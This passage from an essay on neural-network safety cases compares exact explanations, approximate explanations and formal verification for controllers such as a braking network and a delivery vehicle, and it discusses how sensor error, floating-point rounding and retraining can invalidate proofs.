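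Engineers can rarely fix a larger network by editing a few weights, so they usually retrain it, which can change its behaviour anywhere. Prebet and colleagues' first car network broke the safety rule in 14,917 regions. The network they trained to replace it broke the rule in 11,059, so it didn't meet the requirement either. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the second network was smaller and divided its inputs differently.

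### Three views of what explanations are for

Some researchers think that only exact explanations should support safety claims. They argue that an explanation based on a surrogate, a simplified copy of the network, supports such a claim only if the network behaves as the surrogate does. Without proof, this premise may fail in exactly the rare situations that cause accidents, and proving it for every input makes the explanation exact. A reader also can't tell a misleading explanation from a good one by looking at it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that explanation methods without rigour can mislead decision-makers, which is especially serious when the stakes are high. Woods and colleagues reject surrogates as guarantees of safety for much the same reason.

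Others think approximate explanations are good enough for finding hazards if developers state the error and other evidence supports the safety claim. Someone looking for hazards can tolerate false leads, because they can test each one on the real network. A fast approximate method can also examine thousands of decisions by a network that no exact method can handle. For a controller that reads camera images, requiring exact explanations could leave developers with very few. An exact local explanation is also incomplete, since it omits the rest of the operating domain.

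On this view, the main task is to document the limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that explanations often don't mean what people intuitively expect, and that they need accompanying information to be informative. The newsletter article *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* asks what a method leaves out, when the simplification is reliable, what would make it unreliable, and what evidence shows that it is reliable now. For "brake below 50 m", the answers might be:

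- It leaves out any exception too narrow for the samples to reveal.
- It is reliable for estimating how often the car brakes when all gaps are equally likely.
- It becomes unreliable if gaps in traffic cluster around 20 m.
- The evidence is 1,000 random samples without a disagreement, which allows for a disagreement rate of up to 0.3%.

An assessor who read this would know not to use the surrogate for a claim about every gap.

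A third group would base the safety case on verification and testing, and use explanations to help people. A verifier checks the safety claim directly, and nobody has to interpret a chart to use its result. Whether a controller is safe also doesn't depend on how well its users understand it. Woods and colleagues accept part of this view, since they want explanations for users even when a system already has a safety guarantee.

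Imrie and colleagues give an example of a safety argument that doesn't use explanations. A simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it succeeded 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. Model checking on a simplified model built from 5,000 trials gave similar figures. The verification team also ran 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. In these, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the researchers advised returning to an earlier stage of development.

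The targeted tests worked because the team had guessed where the vehicle might struggle. An explanation could have helped them choose other places to test. The measured success rate of 60.8% doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%, because the margin of error with 500 trials is about four percentage points. The researchers also compared the average number of steps with the 20-step limit, but the limit applies to every mission, and many missions could exceed the average.

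The disagreement is partly about terminology. Someone could call the braking controller's region list an explanation because it gives the reason for every decision, or a verification result because it determines whether the requirement holds. Supporters of all three views could accept the list as evidence for the second claim without accepting the surrogate.

People who accept only exact explanations and those who also accept approximate ones differ more on what to do when a proof can't be obtained. The first group would have to restrict the operating domain, choose a simpler controller or not deploy the original one. The second group could accept a claim about the controller's failure rate supported by tests. The choice depends on how much risk is acceptable, which no explanation method can determine.

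They also disagree about whether readers remember a surrogate's stated error. A surrogate is a useful guide if readers do, but it is a hazard if "99.95%" has become "always" by the time the safety case reaches a manager. There is little evidence on which happens more often.

The third source of disagreement is whether the list of requirements is complete. If it is, verification is enough without explanations. But most lists are probably incomplete, and explanations may reveal a hazard that nobody wrote down. It therefore makes sense to use approximate explanations freely when looking for hazards and to require a proof for any claim that contains "every" or "never".

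### What exactness leaves open

A proof can be correct and still concern the wrong requirement. In Imrie and colleagues' example, state 2 means the vehicle has hit the obstacle and state 3 means it has reached the goal. The printed property requires state 2 with a probability of at least 60% and state 3 with a probability of at most 10%, which literally describes a vehicle that usually crashes. Their reported results match the intended meaning, so this is presumably a slip in the paper, but a model checker would check the printed property in the same way as the intended one.

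Sensor error creates another problem, because a statement about the network concerns the distance reading it receives, not the real distance. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the original controller might miss a command at any real distance between about 19.6 and 20.6 m, although its fault is only 5 cm wide. An engineer can often allow for an error of known size. The repaired controller brakes at every reading below 50 m, so it still brakes at a real distance of 42 m if the sensor overestimates by less than 8 m. Such a margin doesn't help if the sensor loses sight of the obstacle and reports 100 m.

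Inputs can also fall outside the range a proof covers. The simulator that Prebet and colleagues used occasionally produced speeds beyond the limits in their model. This would have switched off the shield, so they had to change the limits it checked.

The running code may differ from the network that the verifier analysed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers prove facts about a network computed with real numbers, while computers round the result of each step. The output can therefore depend on the number format and the order of additions. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

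Ordinary engineering can also invalidate a proof, with no deliberate attack involved. Suppose the company stores the repaired controller's numbers in a 16-bit format to fit a cheaper chip. The threshold of 20.1 becomes 20.09375, and 20.2 becomes 20.203125. Even if the chip does everything else exactly, the score beyond the notch is now $53.125 - x$ instead of $50 - x$. The car therefore brakes at gaps up to 53.125 m, exceeding the 52 m limit the engineer had proved.

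Engineers could verify the code itself, but the tools for this are immature. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested software verifiers on neural networks written in C, and half of the verifiers gave a significant number of wrong verdicts. It concludes that certifying a whole implementation is still a long way off. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because engineers can bound its rounding error. For the braking car, they could then require the score to stay above zero by more than that bound.

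After retraining, every exact statement describes a network that is no longer in use. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update a model. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may change a model outside the system owner's control, and the owner may not know that the evidence is out of date. A developer can guard against this by recording a checksum of the weights with each proof and having the car check its own weights against it at start-up. Repeating the analysis may be practical for small controllers. Listing the unsafe regions of the second car network took Prebet and colleagues 1.9 hours, although somebody would then have to review the new list.
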